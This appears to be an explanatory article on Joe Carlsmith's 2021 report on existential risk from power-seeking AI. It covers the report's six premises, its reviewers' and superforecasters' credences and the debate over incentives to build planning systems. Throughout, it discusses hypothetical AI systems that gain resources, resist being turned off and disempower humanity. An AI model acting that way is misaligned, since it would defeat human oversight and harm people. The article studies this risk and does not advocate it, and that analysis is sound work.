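# How likely are strong incentives to build and deploy power-seeking AI? The credences of the 2021 Carlsmith report and its reviewers

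## The 2021 report, its six premises and its reviewers

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction, or some other permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have achieved. Much of the literature on it starts from instrumental convergence, the claim that an agent with almost any goal has some reason to gain and keep power, because money, computing capacity and freedom from interference are usually helpful. This raises the worry that if people build agents more capable than themselves and get the agents' goals somewhat wrong, those agents may compete with people for control of the world and win.

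In April 2021 Joe Carlsmith, a senior research analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, released a draft report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, that set this worry out as an argument with six premises and assigned a probability to each. The report was part of Open Philanthropy's Worldview Investigations project. In the post announcing it, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith (2021) described the views as personal, rough and unstable, and not those of Open Philanthropy. He put a version on the preprint server arXiv in June 2022.

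Carlsmith considered only catastrophes that happen by 2070 and come from AI systems that seek power in ways their designers did not intend. This excludes deliberate misuse by people and accidents in which the system has no tendency to gain power. He argues that an ordinary faulty system may do great harm, but the power it already has limits that harm, and it will not resist when people try to stop it. It is therefore much harder to see how such a failure could go uncorrected until it reached an existential scale.

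### APS systems

The argument concerns AI systems with three properties, which Carlsmith abbreviates to APS: advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.

A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that, when performed at an advanced level, grant significant power in today's world. Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. A system engages in agentic planning if it uses models of how the world works to plan how to reach its objectives, and then carries out those plans. It has strategic awareness if those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over humans and the real-world environment. A rough test is whether the system could work out, about as well as a human, what would happen if it had more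 computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and would use the answers in its planning.

Suppose a retailer hands its whole commercial strategy to an AI system. The system negotiates with suppliers and plans campaigns a year ahead, and does both better than any human executive. It also understands that a larger budget would help it and that the board could end its plans by replacing it. This system is an APS system. A translation program is not one, even if it surpasses the best human translators, because it turns one text into another without choosing among courses of action to bring about some result.

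AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans, but it lacks strategic awareness because its model of the world covers only the board. Writing an excellent business plan on request does not make a language model a planner in Carlsmith's sense, because the model may not have chosen its words to advance any objective. A large collection of systems can count as one APS system if it plans as a whole, even if none of the systems plans by itself.

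Carlsmith deliberately set a low threshold for APS systems. They need not match humans at everything, and he says he erred on the side of including weaker systems, some of which would not threaten anyone. The low threshold makes it more likely that someone will be able to build an APS system by 2070, but less likely that any given one could overpower humanity.

In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, the form on which reviewers gave their answers, Ben Garfinkel thought the concept was a large improvement on "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) but somewhat inelegant. He suggested defining it more briefly as a system that can accurately predict that certain actions would probably give it great and lasting power over its users. Carlsmith replied that this would include a system that only answers questions about plans and pursues nothing itself. He also wanted "advanced" to mean advanced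 by the standards of 2021, so that a system could still qualify in a later world where much stronger defences kept it from gaining much power.

### The six premises and Carlsmith's credences

A credence is a person's subjective probability that a claim is true. Carlsmith gave one for each premise, assuming that the earlier premises hold. The last column below shows the running product of these credences.

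| Premise (by 2070) | Credence, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There will be strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 20.8% |
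| 4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This will scale to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Premise 1 is a forecast of technical progress, and Carlsmith spent little time on it. He pointed to a model by his colleague Ajeya Cotra that gave a probability of more than 65% for "transformative" AI by 2070, to forecasts on the website Metaculus, and to a survey of experts whose median answers for 2066 ranged from 3% to over 50% depending on the wording.

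Premise 2 concerns incentives, in a sense Carlsmith illustrates with a market for tables. If people will buy tables, and the only tables anyone can make (or make efficiently) are flammable, then there are incentives to make flammable tables, even though every buyer would prefer nonflammable ones. Likewise, there are incentives to build a planning, strategically aware machine if people want some work done and such a machine is the best way to do it, even if nobody wants the machine for its own sake. Since the incentive depends on people using the product, the premise applies to deployment as well as construction.

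Premise 3, on the difficulty of alignment, is the hardest to state. Carlsmith calls a system "practically PS-misaligned" (PS for power-seeking) if it would seek power in unintended ways on some input that it will actually receive. Full alignment is a much stricter standard, under which a system would not do this on any physically possible input. Carlsmith expected full alignment to be very difficult but was far less sure about practical alignment, because a system's behaviour depends on the situations people put it in as well as on its goals. The premise also compares the difficulty of building safe APS systems with that of building unsafe ones that people would still want to deploy. Someone could therefore believe that safe APS systems will be very hard to build and still reject the premise, because they expect testing to expose the unsafe ones and nobody to want them.

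The first of the remaining three premises, on high-impact failures, requires damage that Carlsmith equated to about six Hurricane Katrinas. That is still far less than the outcome in premise 5, and his 40% credence in premise 5 reflects that gap. He said he had not thought much about premise 6. He loosely followed the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to human civilisation.

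The arithmetic rests on conditional probability, the probability of one claim on the assumption that another is true. If a football match has a 50% chance of going ahead, and the home side has an 80% chance of winning if it does, the chance of a home win that day is 50% × 80% = 40%. In symbols, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), and the same rule extends to any number of steps:

65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 5%.

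Carlsmith's 80% on incentives is conditional on APS systems being feasible by 2070. His probability that such systems will be feasible by then and that people will have strong incentives to build them is 52%. Someone who thinks APS systems are unlikely to be feasible by 2070 can consistently give the same 80%, or a higher figure, so readers can compare credences on incentives between people who disagree greatly about how fast AI will advance.

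The 5% is strictly a lower bound on the probability of a power-seeking catastrophe, since one could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, somebody might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. He also acknowledged that splitting an event into many steps can push the total too low.

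In a May 2022 note, Carlsmith raised his probability of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 to over 10%. He gave no new figures for the separate premises, so the note does not show whether his view of incentives had changed. He later condensed the argument into *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI (shorter version)*, a chapter in the Oxford University Press collection *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025). The reviewers were responding to the long report, so its six credences from 2021 are the ones to compare with theirs. The public spreadsheet of the reviewers' answers lists those credences in its bottom row for reference.

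### The reviewers

Open Philanthropy solicited the reviews, and Carlsmith (2021) published them in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* on 16 December 2021, with replies to some. He added Eli Lifland's review in October 2022 and Ben Levinstein's in July 2023, bringing the total to twelve. An academic economist who works on AI also wrote a review but declined to make it public in the same format. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put a very similar set of questions to 21 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments.

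Four of the twelve reviewers are academic philosophers. Levinstein, of the University of Illinois, works on formal epistemology, the mathematical study of rational belief. Christian Tarsney and David Thorstad were then at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, which studies how to do the most good with limited resources. Thorstad later co-edited the collection that includes Carlsmith's chapter. David Wallace, of the University of Pittsburgh, is best known as a philosopher of physics.

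Another four worked on risks from AI. Garfinkel was a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and had publicly questioned the classic arguments for AI risk. Daniel Kokotajlo was at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that aimed to prevent suffering on a very large scale. Nate Soares ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff had long held that AI alignment is extremely difficult. His review also appeared separately as *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* Neel Nanda was a recent mathematics graduate starting out in AI safety research.

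Leopold Aschenbrenner, a young economics researcher, had written on economic growth and existential risk, and described himself as less steeped in the AI debate. Lifland was a competitive forecaster. One anonymous reviewer was a software engineer on an AI research team, and the other was an academic computer scientist.

The reviewers are not a sample of expert opinion and were not meant to be one. Carlsmith explained that Open Philanthropy approached a few people because it expected them to have well-developed views that differed from the report's, in either direction. It approached others to learn how thoughtful people from different backgrounds would react. Some reviewers came through a note to the Global Priorities Institute, and a few in other ways. Garfinkel and Soares already knew the material, since the report's acknowledgements list them among the people who gave input at earlier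 stages.

A commenter on the published reviews was surprised by the choice of reviewers, especially the lack of mainstream machine-learning researchers. Carlsmith answered that he would be glad to see more reviews from them, but that their reaction in particular had not been the priority. The objection has some force for the incentives premise, which depends partly on what kinds of system the available training methods will tend to produce. People who train large models for a living might be expected to know more about that than philosophers do. The objection has less force on the question of what companies and governments will want, since machine-learning researchers have no special authority there. Carlsmith also warned that the people he talked to most about these matters were heavily selected for being concerned about them.

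### What a rough probability meant

Open Philanthropy told reviewers in the form's instructions, which Aschenbrenner's *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021) reproduces, that some questions would involve "rough subjective probabilities" for imprecisely defined claims. It wanted a loose sense of each reviewer's attitude to a claim, and preferred even rough numbers to words such as "plausible" or "significant risk", which readers interpret differently.

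A footnote gives one way to interpret such numbers, through preferences between lotteries. For example, someone who thinks Kanye West has less than a 10% chance of being the next president of the United States would prefer a lottery that pays $10,000 if a ten-sided die comes up 1 to one that pays $10,000 if West becomes president.

The same comparison works for any credence. Suppose a bag holds 100 balls, 80 of them red. A reviewer whose credence in the incentives premise is exactly 80% would be indifferent between a bet that pays $10,000 if a ball drawn at random is red and one that pays $10,000 if there turn out to be strong incentives to build APS systems. The premise is conditional on such systems becoming feasible, so both bets are cancelled if they never do. A reviewer who prefers the bet on incentives has a credence above 80%.

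In practice nobody could settle the second lottery, because the report doesn't specify how strong incentives must be to count as "strong". Carlsmith conceded that he had not formulated the premises precisely enough for a prediction market. He also noted that people who disagree about a premise may interpret it differently, and the same must be true of people who agree. Two reviewers who both write 80% for incentives may have in mind different amounts of commercial demand or different definitions of planning. Carlsmith thought the overall probability of permanent human disempowerment by 2070 was less ambiguous than the premises that lead to it.

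## What the reviewers were asked and the figures they gave

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith worded the incentives premise in two ways. In the introduction, it is "There will be strong incentives to build and deploy APS systems". The closing section, where he gives his 80% credence, omits "and deploy". Open Philanthropy used the shorter wording on the form it sent to reviewers. Reviewers were to assume, as Carlsmith did, that APS systems will be feasible by 2070.

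For most commercial products the two wordings are nearly equivalent, since a firm has little reason to build what it doesn't intend to sell or use. They differ for things that people want to have but not use, such as nuclear weapons, which a government may have strong incentives to build and equally strong incentives never to fire. Someone who expected AI laboratories to build APS systems to study them or to keep up with a rival, and then to leave them in the laboratory, could answer 90% on the form but would have to give a lower figure for the wording in the introduction.

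Carlsmith's definition of deployment narrows this gap somewhat. He means the point at which a system leaves development and testing and gains real-world influence, even if only through people following its instructions. A system that plans a military campaign from inside a sealed building is therefore deployed if the generals act on its plans.

Reviewers had to judge whether the automation of advanced capabilities will involve agentic planning and strategic awareness, not whether people will want powerful AI at all. Carlsmith assumed strong incentives to automate advanced capabilities in general, and Open Philanthropy repeated this assumption on the form, just above the question. Someone who expects a huge AI industry made up of specialised tools that don't plan, individually or together, should therefore give the incentives premise a low probability.

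### The footnote on flammable tables

A footnote to the question returns to the example of flammable tables. If they are the only kind anyone can make, there are incentives to make them, even if buyers would prefer fire-resistant ones. In the body of the report, Carlsmith makes the example a little stronger by supposing that people would pay as much or more for fire-resistant tables.

The footnote matters because Carlsmith has three reasons for expecting people to build APS systems, and only one is an incentive in the everyday sense. First, planning and strategic awareness may be useful, so customers want systems that have them. Second, the cheapest training method may produce them even though the task doesn't need them. Third, they may arise in any sufficiently sophisticated system without anyone aiming for them, and perhaps without the designers being able to tell. Carlsmith counts all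 three as incentives, so on his usage, a company that sets out to build a very good text predictor and unknowingly gets a system that plans has responded to an incentive to build an APS system.

This makes the premise easier to satisfy than it sounds, and it means that people can give the same figure for different reasons. Garfinkel and Carlsmith both gave 80%, but Garfinkel found only the argument from available techniques really compelling, while Carlsmith put the most weight on usefulness.

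In the example, flammability stands for planning and strategic awareness. Because fire is dangerous, a reader may instead take the flammable table to stand for a misaligned AI system and conclude that the premise is about the temptation to build dangerous machines. Incentives to build an APS system count fully towards the premise even if the system never seeks power in unintended ways. A reviewer could consistently give 95% for incentives and 1% for alignment difficulty if they expected everyone to build planning systems and nearly all of those systems to be safe.

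### Where deployment comes in

Reviewers were not asked for a separate probability that developers will deploy doubtful systems. The form's "Deployment" section, which follows the one on alignment, summarises Carlsmith's reasons for thinking that people might deploy practically PS-misaligned systems, and reviewers could comment on them. But the probability requested at the end of that section is for the alignment difficulty premise. The alignment section ends without a request for a probability, and the high-impact failures premise comes later, under "Correction".

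Deployment therefore enters the estimate at two points besides the incentives premise. The unsafe systems compared in the alignment difficulty premise must be "at least superficially attractive to deploy anyway", though according to the form, decision-makers need not know that these systems are misaligned. People might be tempted to deploy them out of ignorance or a willingness to take risks, but the premise can be true even if nobody does. The high-impact failures premise requires actual deployment, because the damage has to come from deployed systems.

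A reviewer might believe that companies will be extremely cautious and will shelve any system about which they have serious doubts. She could lower her figure for alignment difficulty, because cautious companies will not find unsafe systems attractive to deploy. Or she could lower her figure for high-impact failures, because the systems may look attractive but will never leave the laboratory. If she lowers both for the same reason, she counts the caution twice. When she answers the later question, about high-impact failures, she has to assume that the alignment difficulty premise is true, and so that some unsafe systems do look attractive to deploy.

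Garfinkel's answers show that a figure's position on the form is a poor guide to the reasoning behind it. He entered his 15% for alignment difficulty directly under the discussion of deployment, but he largely agreed with that discussion. He said that the reasons why people might use systems they know to be misaligned had changed his views more than anything else in the report. His objections were to the section on alignment, which he found the least convincing, so the 15% mainly reflects doubt that safe systems will be so hard to build.

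Misaligned APS systems can cause a trillion dollars of damage only if someone deploys them, so a reviewer's credence that they will be deployed, given the first three premises, must be at least as high as the reviewer's credence in high-impact failures. Wallace's 95% on high-impact failures therefore implies at least 95% on deployment. A low figure for high-impact failures does not imply a low figure for deployment. One of the anonymous reviewers gave 10% and was optimistic that early accidents and people's reactions to them would prevent the worst failures, a view compatible with expecting many deployments.

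Carlsmith himself thought that incentives and the attraction of deployment were connected. In an appendix he condensed the argument to three premises, leaving out incentives altogether, and put alignment difficulty at 35% instead of 40%. He explained that without strong incentives to build APS systems it is harder for an unsafe one to be even superficially attractive to deploy. His two figures imply a third. If strong incentives have a probability of 80%, and alignment difficulty has a probability of 40% with them and *x* without them, then

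0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × *x* = 0.35,

which gives *x* = 0.15. Carlsmith's figures are rough, so the 15% is rougher still, but on his view the alignment difficulty premise is well over twice as likely with strong incentives as without them.

### The reviewers' figures

The table gives each reviewer's credence in the three premises that involve incentives or deployment, and their overall probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. The credence in each premise assumes that the earlier premises are true.

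| Reviewer | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.00002% |
| Nanda | 50% | 70% | 63% | 9% |
| Anonymous 1 (software engineer) | 50% | 80% | 10% | 2% |
| Anonymous 2 (computer scientist) | 50% | none given | over 80% | under 0.001% |
| Levinstein | 65% | 65% | 80% | 12% |
| Aschenbrenner | 80% | 40% | 65% | 0.5% |
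| Garfinkel | 80% | 15% | 50% | 0.4% |
| Tarsney | 80% | 50% | 40% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 80% | 30% | 95% | 2% |
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 75% | 90% | 65% |
| Lifland | 90% | 75% | 90% | 30% |
| Soares | no separate figure | 95%, assuming only feasibility | no separate figure | over 77% |
| *Carlsmith, for comparison* | 80% | 40% | 65% | 5% |

Soares's row differs from the others because he divided the argument differently. In the public spreadsheet of answers, one of his merged cells covers incentives and alignment difficulty, and another covers the last three premises. His three figures correspond to the steps of the shorter argument in Carlsmith's appendix. Soares gave 85% for feasibility, 95% for a premise like alignment difficulty assuming only feasibility, and 95% for existential catastrophe given both. Carlsmith's figures for the same steps were 65%, 35% and 20%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's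 "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares called the 5% estimate much too low.

Soares's missing figure for incentives is probably high. If the alignment difficulty premise had only a 15% chance of being true without strong incentives, as Carlsmith's figures imply, Soares would have to put incentives at about 94% or more to reach his 95% for the premise. But he may have thought the premise likely even without strong incentives, in which case his 95% would be weaker evidence about his view of incentives. It would be a mistake to fill in a number for him, so the averages below leave him out.

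The second anonymous reviewer gave no figure for alignment difficulty and only a lower bound for high-impact failures. This reviewer had reservations about the definition of an APS system, which affects every later answer.

Open Philanthropy wanted the overall figure to cover scenarios in which all six premises are true, so in principle it should equal the product of the six credences. For most reviewers it does, to within rounding. Kokotajlo's six credences multiply to about 44%, but he gave 65% overall. He worried about the multiple-stage fallacy, the alleged error of reaching too low a total by splitting an event into many steps.

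The meaning of the high-impact failures column perhaps varies the most between reviewers. Garfinkel found this premise hard to judge separately from the next one, the disempowerment of humanity, because he did not know what sort of event to imagine. The possibilities he listed included a financial crash, a pandemic, the collapse of a valuable corporation and a policy that slows economic growth, which might involve very different degrees of misalignment. He would have preferred to skip the premise and estimate disempowerment directly. Carlsmith agreed that the premise was somewhat ambiguous.

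### How far they disagreed

Eleven reviewers gave a probability for strong incentives: 20%, 50%, 50%, 50%, 65%, 80%, 80%, 80%, 80%, 90% and 90%. The median is 80%, the same as Carlsmith's figure. The mean is lower, at about 67%, mostly because of Thorstad's 20% and the three reviewers at 50%. Without Thorstad, the mean would be 71.5%.

The next table compares these answers with those on the other two premises. It treats the second anonymous reviewer's answer of "over 80%" on high-impact failures as 80%. The last column leaves out the two highest and the two lowest answers.

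| Premise | Answers | Lowest to highest | Median | Mean | Without the extremes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives | 11 | 20% to 90% | 80% | 67% | 50% to 80% |
| Alignment difficulty | 10 | 0.1% to 80% | 57.5% | 50% | 30% to 75% |
| High-impact failures | 11 | 10% to 95% | 65% | 63% | 40% to 90% |

In percentage points, the gap between the lowest and highest figures is similar for the three premises: 70 for incentives, 80 for alignment difficulty and 85 for high-impact failures. But the credences are multiplied together, so it makes more sense to compare them by ratio. The highest figure for incentives is 4.5 times the lowest. The ratio is 9.5 for high-impact failures and 800 for alignment difficulty, where Thorstad gave 0.1 per cent. Without Thorstad's figures, the ratios are 1.8 for incentives, 5.3 for alignment difficulty and 9.5 for high-impact failures. By this measure the reviewers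 disagreed least about incentives, with or without Thorstad, which limits how much their disagreement on this premise can change the total.

Some of the agreement may be weaker than it looks, because reviewers answered after reading a report in which Carlsmith had already given his own numbers. Four of the eleven gave exactly his 80% for incentives, while on the other two premises only Aschenbrenner repeated his figure. The four may have found his case persuasive, chosen 80% as a natural round number for "probably, but not certainly", or stayed close to an estimate they had just read, as people tend to do. We can't tell from the figures which explanation is right.

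A reviewer's credence on incentives is also a poor guide to how worried they were overall. The four reviewers who, like Carlsmith, put strong incentives at 80% all reached a lower total than his, between 0.4% and 3.5%. Nanda and Levinstein both thought strong incentives less likely than he did, but reached totals of 9% and 12%.

### The 2023 superforecaster survey

Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment for the superforecasters' review of the report. The project had begun in 2022 with the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund connected with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding when FTX collapsed.

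The superforecasters' survey had one question, about the multiple-stage fallacy, that was not on the earlier form. The question was whether the product of their credences differed significantly from the probability they would have given if they had estimated the outcome directly, and in which direction. Good Judgment also asked for forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive and of the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI.

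The forecasters first worked alone. Good Judgment then posted the questions on a platform where they could work together, question one another's reasoning and revise their answers. Other superforecasters added judgments at this stage, so the final figures may reflect more than the original 21 people. After a last round of updates in May 2023, Good Judgment took the median of everyone's latest forecast. Carlsmith published the results that October.

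The table compares these medians with Carlsmith's credences and the medians of the twelve earlier reviewers. Each median in the reviewers' column includes everyone who gave a figure for that row, and counts an answer such as "over 99%" as 99%.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Reviewers, median | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems feasible | 65% | 70% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 80% | 90% |
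| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 57.5% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 50% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | about 3% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more confident about incentives than Carlsmith, and their median equals the highest figure any of the twelve reviewers gave for that premise. They also gave higher figures than he did for feasibility and for alignment difficulty, where they almost exactly matched the reviewers. On the last three premises, their figures were far below those of both Carlsmith and the reviewers.

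Their overall figure of 1% differs from the product of their six medians, which is about 0.2%. The two figures are consistent, because the median of a group's totals need not equal the product of its medians for each step. Suppose three forecasters consider an event with two steps. One gives the steps 100% and 20%, another gives 20% and 100%, and the third gives 20% to both. The median for each step is 20%, so the product of the medians is 4%. But the forecasters' totals are 20%, 20% and 4%, so the median total is 20%.

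Definitions also complicated the superforecasters' answers. One superforecaster gave two sets of answers, based on different understandings of strategic awareness, and Carlsmith averaged them in the public spreadsheet of first-round answers. The group's median for AGI by 2070 was 40%, half its figure for the feasibility of APS systems by the same year. The two are compatible, because a system can meet the definition of APS without being AGI, but Carlsmith wondered whether the difference in definition justified so large a gap.

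The superforecasters gave 58% for alignment difficulty and 25% for high-impact failures, the two premises that mention deployment. They may have given the lower figure because they doubted that developers would release such systems, or because they expected people to contain the failures before the damage reached a trillion dollars. We can't tell which from the median for high-impact failures alone.

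## Reasons for a figure of about 80% on incentives

Carlsmith first gives reasons to doubt that an automated economy will contain many APS systems. Translating languages, classifying proteins and predicting how people will respond don't seem to require planning, at least at the level AI had reached by 2021, and other tasks may be similar. Specialised systems may need little understanding of the wider world, much as a factory worker can do one job well without knowing the company's strategy. Developers may also avoid planning and strategic awareness because these properties are dangerous or because systems with them may deserve moral concern. Carlsmith expects other kinds of AI to be widespread either way. He gives 80% because he thinks three pressures will probably produce APS systems as well.

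### The three pressures

Carlsmith puts the most weight on usefulness. Planning helps most in new situations where trial and error is impractical. A company entering a foreign market, for example, can't launch its product a thousand times to see what works, so it has to predict the results of each course of action and choose the best. Carlsmith argues that many of the tasks people care about are like this, including running experiments and pursuing military or political goals, as are many smaller tasks within them, such as allocating resources. Strategic awareness is also useful, because a system that can't recognise who has power and how they might use it will give bad business or military advice.

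Planning may help even a system that only answers questions. For example, a forecasting system could do better by planning which data to examine and which line of reasoning to pursue. In a footnote, Carlsmith quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who argues that customers really want AI that acts. People want to reach their destination without driving, and good advice about the route is only a substitute. Branwen concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of such systems, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

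A company might try to avoid building an APS system by dividing the work among specialised tools. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive's long-term planning with four systems. One predicts how a plan would affect earnings, another generates plans that the predictor rates highly, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and the last breaks the plan into tasks. None of the four aims to raise the company's earnings by itself, but the company designed the combination to do so, and the combination therefore counts as an APS system. People could do some of the steps themselves as a check, but Carlsmith thinks the pressure to automate those steps will grow as the machines get faster and the people slow them down.

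The argument from available techniques applies even to tasks that don't need planning. Developers may lack the data to automate most useful tasks one by one, so they may prefer a single system that can learn a new task from a few examples. The best way to build one might be to train planning systems that broadly understand how the world works, for example by having many artificial agents compete in a simulated environment, and then adapt them to particular tasks with a little extra training. Developers also commonly teach AI systems about the world by training them on huge amounts of internet text, and Carlsmith notes that this makes it hard to keep a system ignorant of its strategic situation.

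Finally, planning might arise as a byproduct of sophistication, as in the example of the text predictor, because planning helps a system predict. Carlsmith cites an analogy from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Natural selection favoured only reproduction, but it eventually produced humans, who plan. Systems might also infer strategically important facts from information that looked harmless to their developers.

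### Carlsmith's 80% and the missing 20%

Carlsmith says his 80% comes mainly from expecting planning and strategic awareness to be necessary or very helpful for many tasks, and partly from the other two pressures. The 20% comes mainly from the possibility that this expectation is wrong. Collections of specialised systems might do the work without planning, even collectively, or it might be done by neural networks whose behaviour can't be predicted well by treating them as planners. In these scenarios, he writes, non-APS systems are "basically the only game in town".

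Carlsmith has a reason to distrust his own expectation. People do many things by planning, so it is natural to think that a machine would have to plan to do them too, and his impression is that such predictions have a poor record. Writing complex code and playing the strategy game StarCraft seemed to require high-level planning, but in 2021 it was unclear whether the AI systems that did these things were planning. Driving seemed to require a broad understanding of what is going on, but the self-driving cars of the time had little of it.

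Carlsmith doesn't divide the 80% among the three pressures. One division that fits his remarks is a 70% chance that usefulness alone creates strong incentives and, if it doesn't, a one-in-three chance that techniques or byproducts do:

0.70 + 0.30 × 1/3 = 0.80.

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why Carlsmith could call the failure of the usefulness argument "a substantial source of comfort". On this division, learning that APS systems are not especially useful would cut his credence in strong incentives from 80% to about 33%. It would also weaken the argument from byproducts, because Carlsmith points out that planning is more likely to arise unintentionally in a highly optimised system if it is a useful way to think. Most of the remaining credence would come from available techniques. In his reply to Aschenbrenner, Carlsmith added that the later premises also depend on the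 value of planning.

### Aschenbrenner and economic growth

Aschenbrenner found all three reasons persuasive and, like Carlsmith, gave the most weight to usefulness, for which he offered his own economic argument. He thought it quite plausible that AI could cause explosive growth, far faster than any in the past, only if people build APS systems. He reasoned that "oracle" AIs, which answer questions and leave the rest to people, would probably complement human labour instead of replacing it. If explosive growth requires APS systems, the incentives to build them are extremely large.

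Suppose a manager spends 70% of her working time finding things out and 30% deciding and acting. A perfect oracle removes the 70%, so she can do about 3.3 times as much work (1 ÷ 0.30). No oracle can help her do more than that, because her own time is now the limit. A system that also decides and acts removes this limit, and a company can run as many copies of it as it has computers for. The company can then spend part of what it earns on computers to run more copies, which earn more.

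The growth argument gives some support to a high figure even if AI develops as Aschenbrenner expected. He expected APS systems to arrive later than other highly capable AI, because he thought long-range planning would be very hard. By then, companies would already have human-level language models and many narrow tools. On the growth argument, these tools would make the remaining human work a larger share of the total, and so make a system that could take over that work more valuable, even though one might expect them to reduce demand for it.

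The argument is weaker against tools that do a task outright. A translation program replaces a translator's labour without planning, and developers might automate much of the economy this way, task by task. Aschenbrenner's argument works only if some important part of the work, such as management, is hard to automate like this. But the incentives premise doesn't require explosive growth. A company that can save its managers' salaries has a strong reason to buy an APS system even if economic growth doesn't speed up.

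Aschenbrenner's figure seems to be based more on Carlsmith's estimate than on this argument. "Joe gives 80%; that seems right to me," he wrote, and he accepted Carlsmith's figures for alignment difficulty and high-impact failures in the same way. He changed Carlsmith's numbers where he had an objection, cutting feasibility from 65% to 25% and disempowerment from 40% to 20%. His 80% therefore shows that he had no objection to Carlsmith's estimate, but it is weaker evidence that he would have reached the same number by himself.

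### Garfinkel and available techniques

Garfinkel agreed that there will be strong incentives but denied that planning systems are inherently more useful than others. In his view, a system can in principle learn any useful behaviour from experience alone. He gave the example of AlphaGo, which combines a neural network that proposes moves with a tree search that plays out possible continuations to choose among them. He argued that the network could become as strong as the full program without the search if it had enough additional games to learn from.

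The argument from available techniques concerns the amount of experience this would take. Computers can easily play Go against themselves, but a system that runs a company or fights a war can't gather millions of examples by trying things out. Engineers also can't write an accurate simulator by hand for every field. Garfinkel therefore expected that it would often be very valuable to let AI systems generate their own simulations, at least in part, and use them to work out what to do. Most such systems would count as planners.

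Garfinkel doubted that planning would emerge as a byproduct of training, and thought it almost certainly wrong that it emerges whenever developers optimise a system hard enough. A feedforward network passes information once from input to output, and he couldn't see how one could plan after training had ended, however large it was. He thought networks with some recurrence, which carry information from one step to the next, might develop planning by themselves, but he was not at all confident of it. He suggested that the most relevant evidence would be models that perform dramatically better with more time to think. Since 2024, developers have released language models that perform much better when they reason for longer. But developers train these models to use the extra time, so the models support the argument from available techniques more directly than the argument from byproducts.

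On strategic awareness, Garfinkel was closer to Carlsmith. He thought that if planning emerges by itself, it would probably be very hard to stop planners from becoming strategically aware in some circumstances. He was less sure of this if engineers design the planning process, but still expected strategic awareness to be very hard to avoid.

### What counts as planning

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "planning". Garfinkel drew on Richard Sutton's textbook on reinforcement learning, the method of training a system by rewarding it for good results. A system's policy is its rule for turning inputs into actions. The system can improve its policy by trying things in the real world, or by using a simulation to predict what would happen. Garfinkel calls the second process planning when the simulation is somehow internal to the system. For instance, a person with several errands may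 find a shorter route by thinking for a minute before leaving home.

In his reply to Garfinkel, Carlsmith said he cared about how a system decides what to do in a particular case, whether or not its general policy changes. A network with fixed weights is planning in his sense if it internally predicts the results of several actions and chooses one on that basis. He also gave examples of tasks that seem to require this kind of planning, such as arriving on a new planet and building a working car from unfamiliar materials within a fixed time. He found it hard to see how a system could do that without predicting the results of its actions.

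After Carlsmith published the reviews, he and Garfinkel continued the discussion, and Garfinkel returned to AlphaGo. With tree search, AlphaGo can improve its choice of move by searching for longer, but the network alone plays whatever move its training has made it favour, however much time it has. The network may play as well as a human, but Garfinkel didn't think it was doing what a human does when thinking through a game. He allowed that, in a looser sense, a network might plan in a single pass if its internal computations were roughly equivalent to a search, but he thought this would take a huge number of layers.

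Carlsmith said that this looser sense was closest to his own. To distinguish it from Garfinkel's, he suggested giving a system the same problem twice and asking whether the simulations it ran the first time could improve its second answer. Carlsmith took Garfinkel's sense, but not his own, to require passing this test. But the test doesn't fit Garfinkel's example of AlphaGo very well. If AlphaGo discards its search after each attempt, it will do no better on the second, but Garfinkel still regards it as a planner. He seems to care more about whether extra simulation during a single attempt leads to a better decision.

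The table shows how the three reasons fare under each meaning.

| Reason | Garfinkel's meaning: simulation improves the policy without new experience | Carlsmith's meaning: simulated consequences determine the choice of action |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Fails as a separate reason, since enough experience can replace planning | Survives, since unfamiliar tasks seem to require planning |
| Available techniques | Survives, since planning greatly reduces the experience needed | Survives for the same reason |
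| Byproducts | Fails for simple feedforward networks and is uncertain for recurrent ones | Survives as a possibility, even for feedforward networks |

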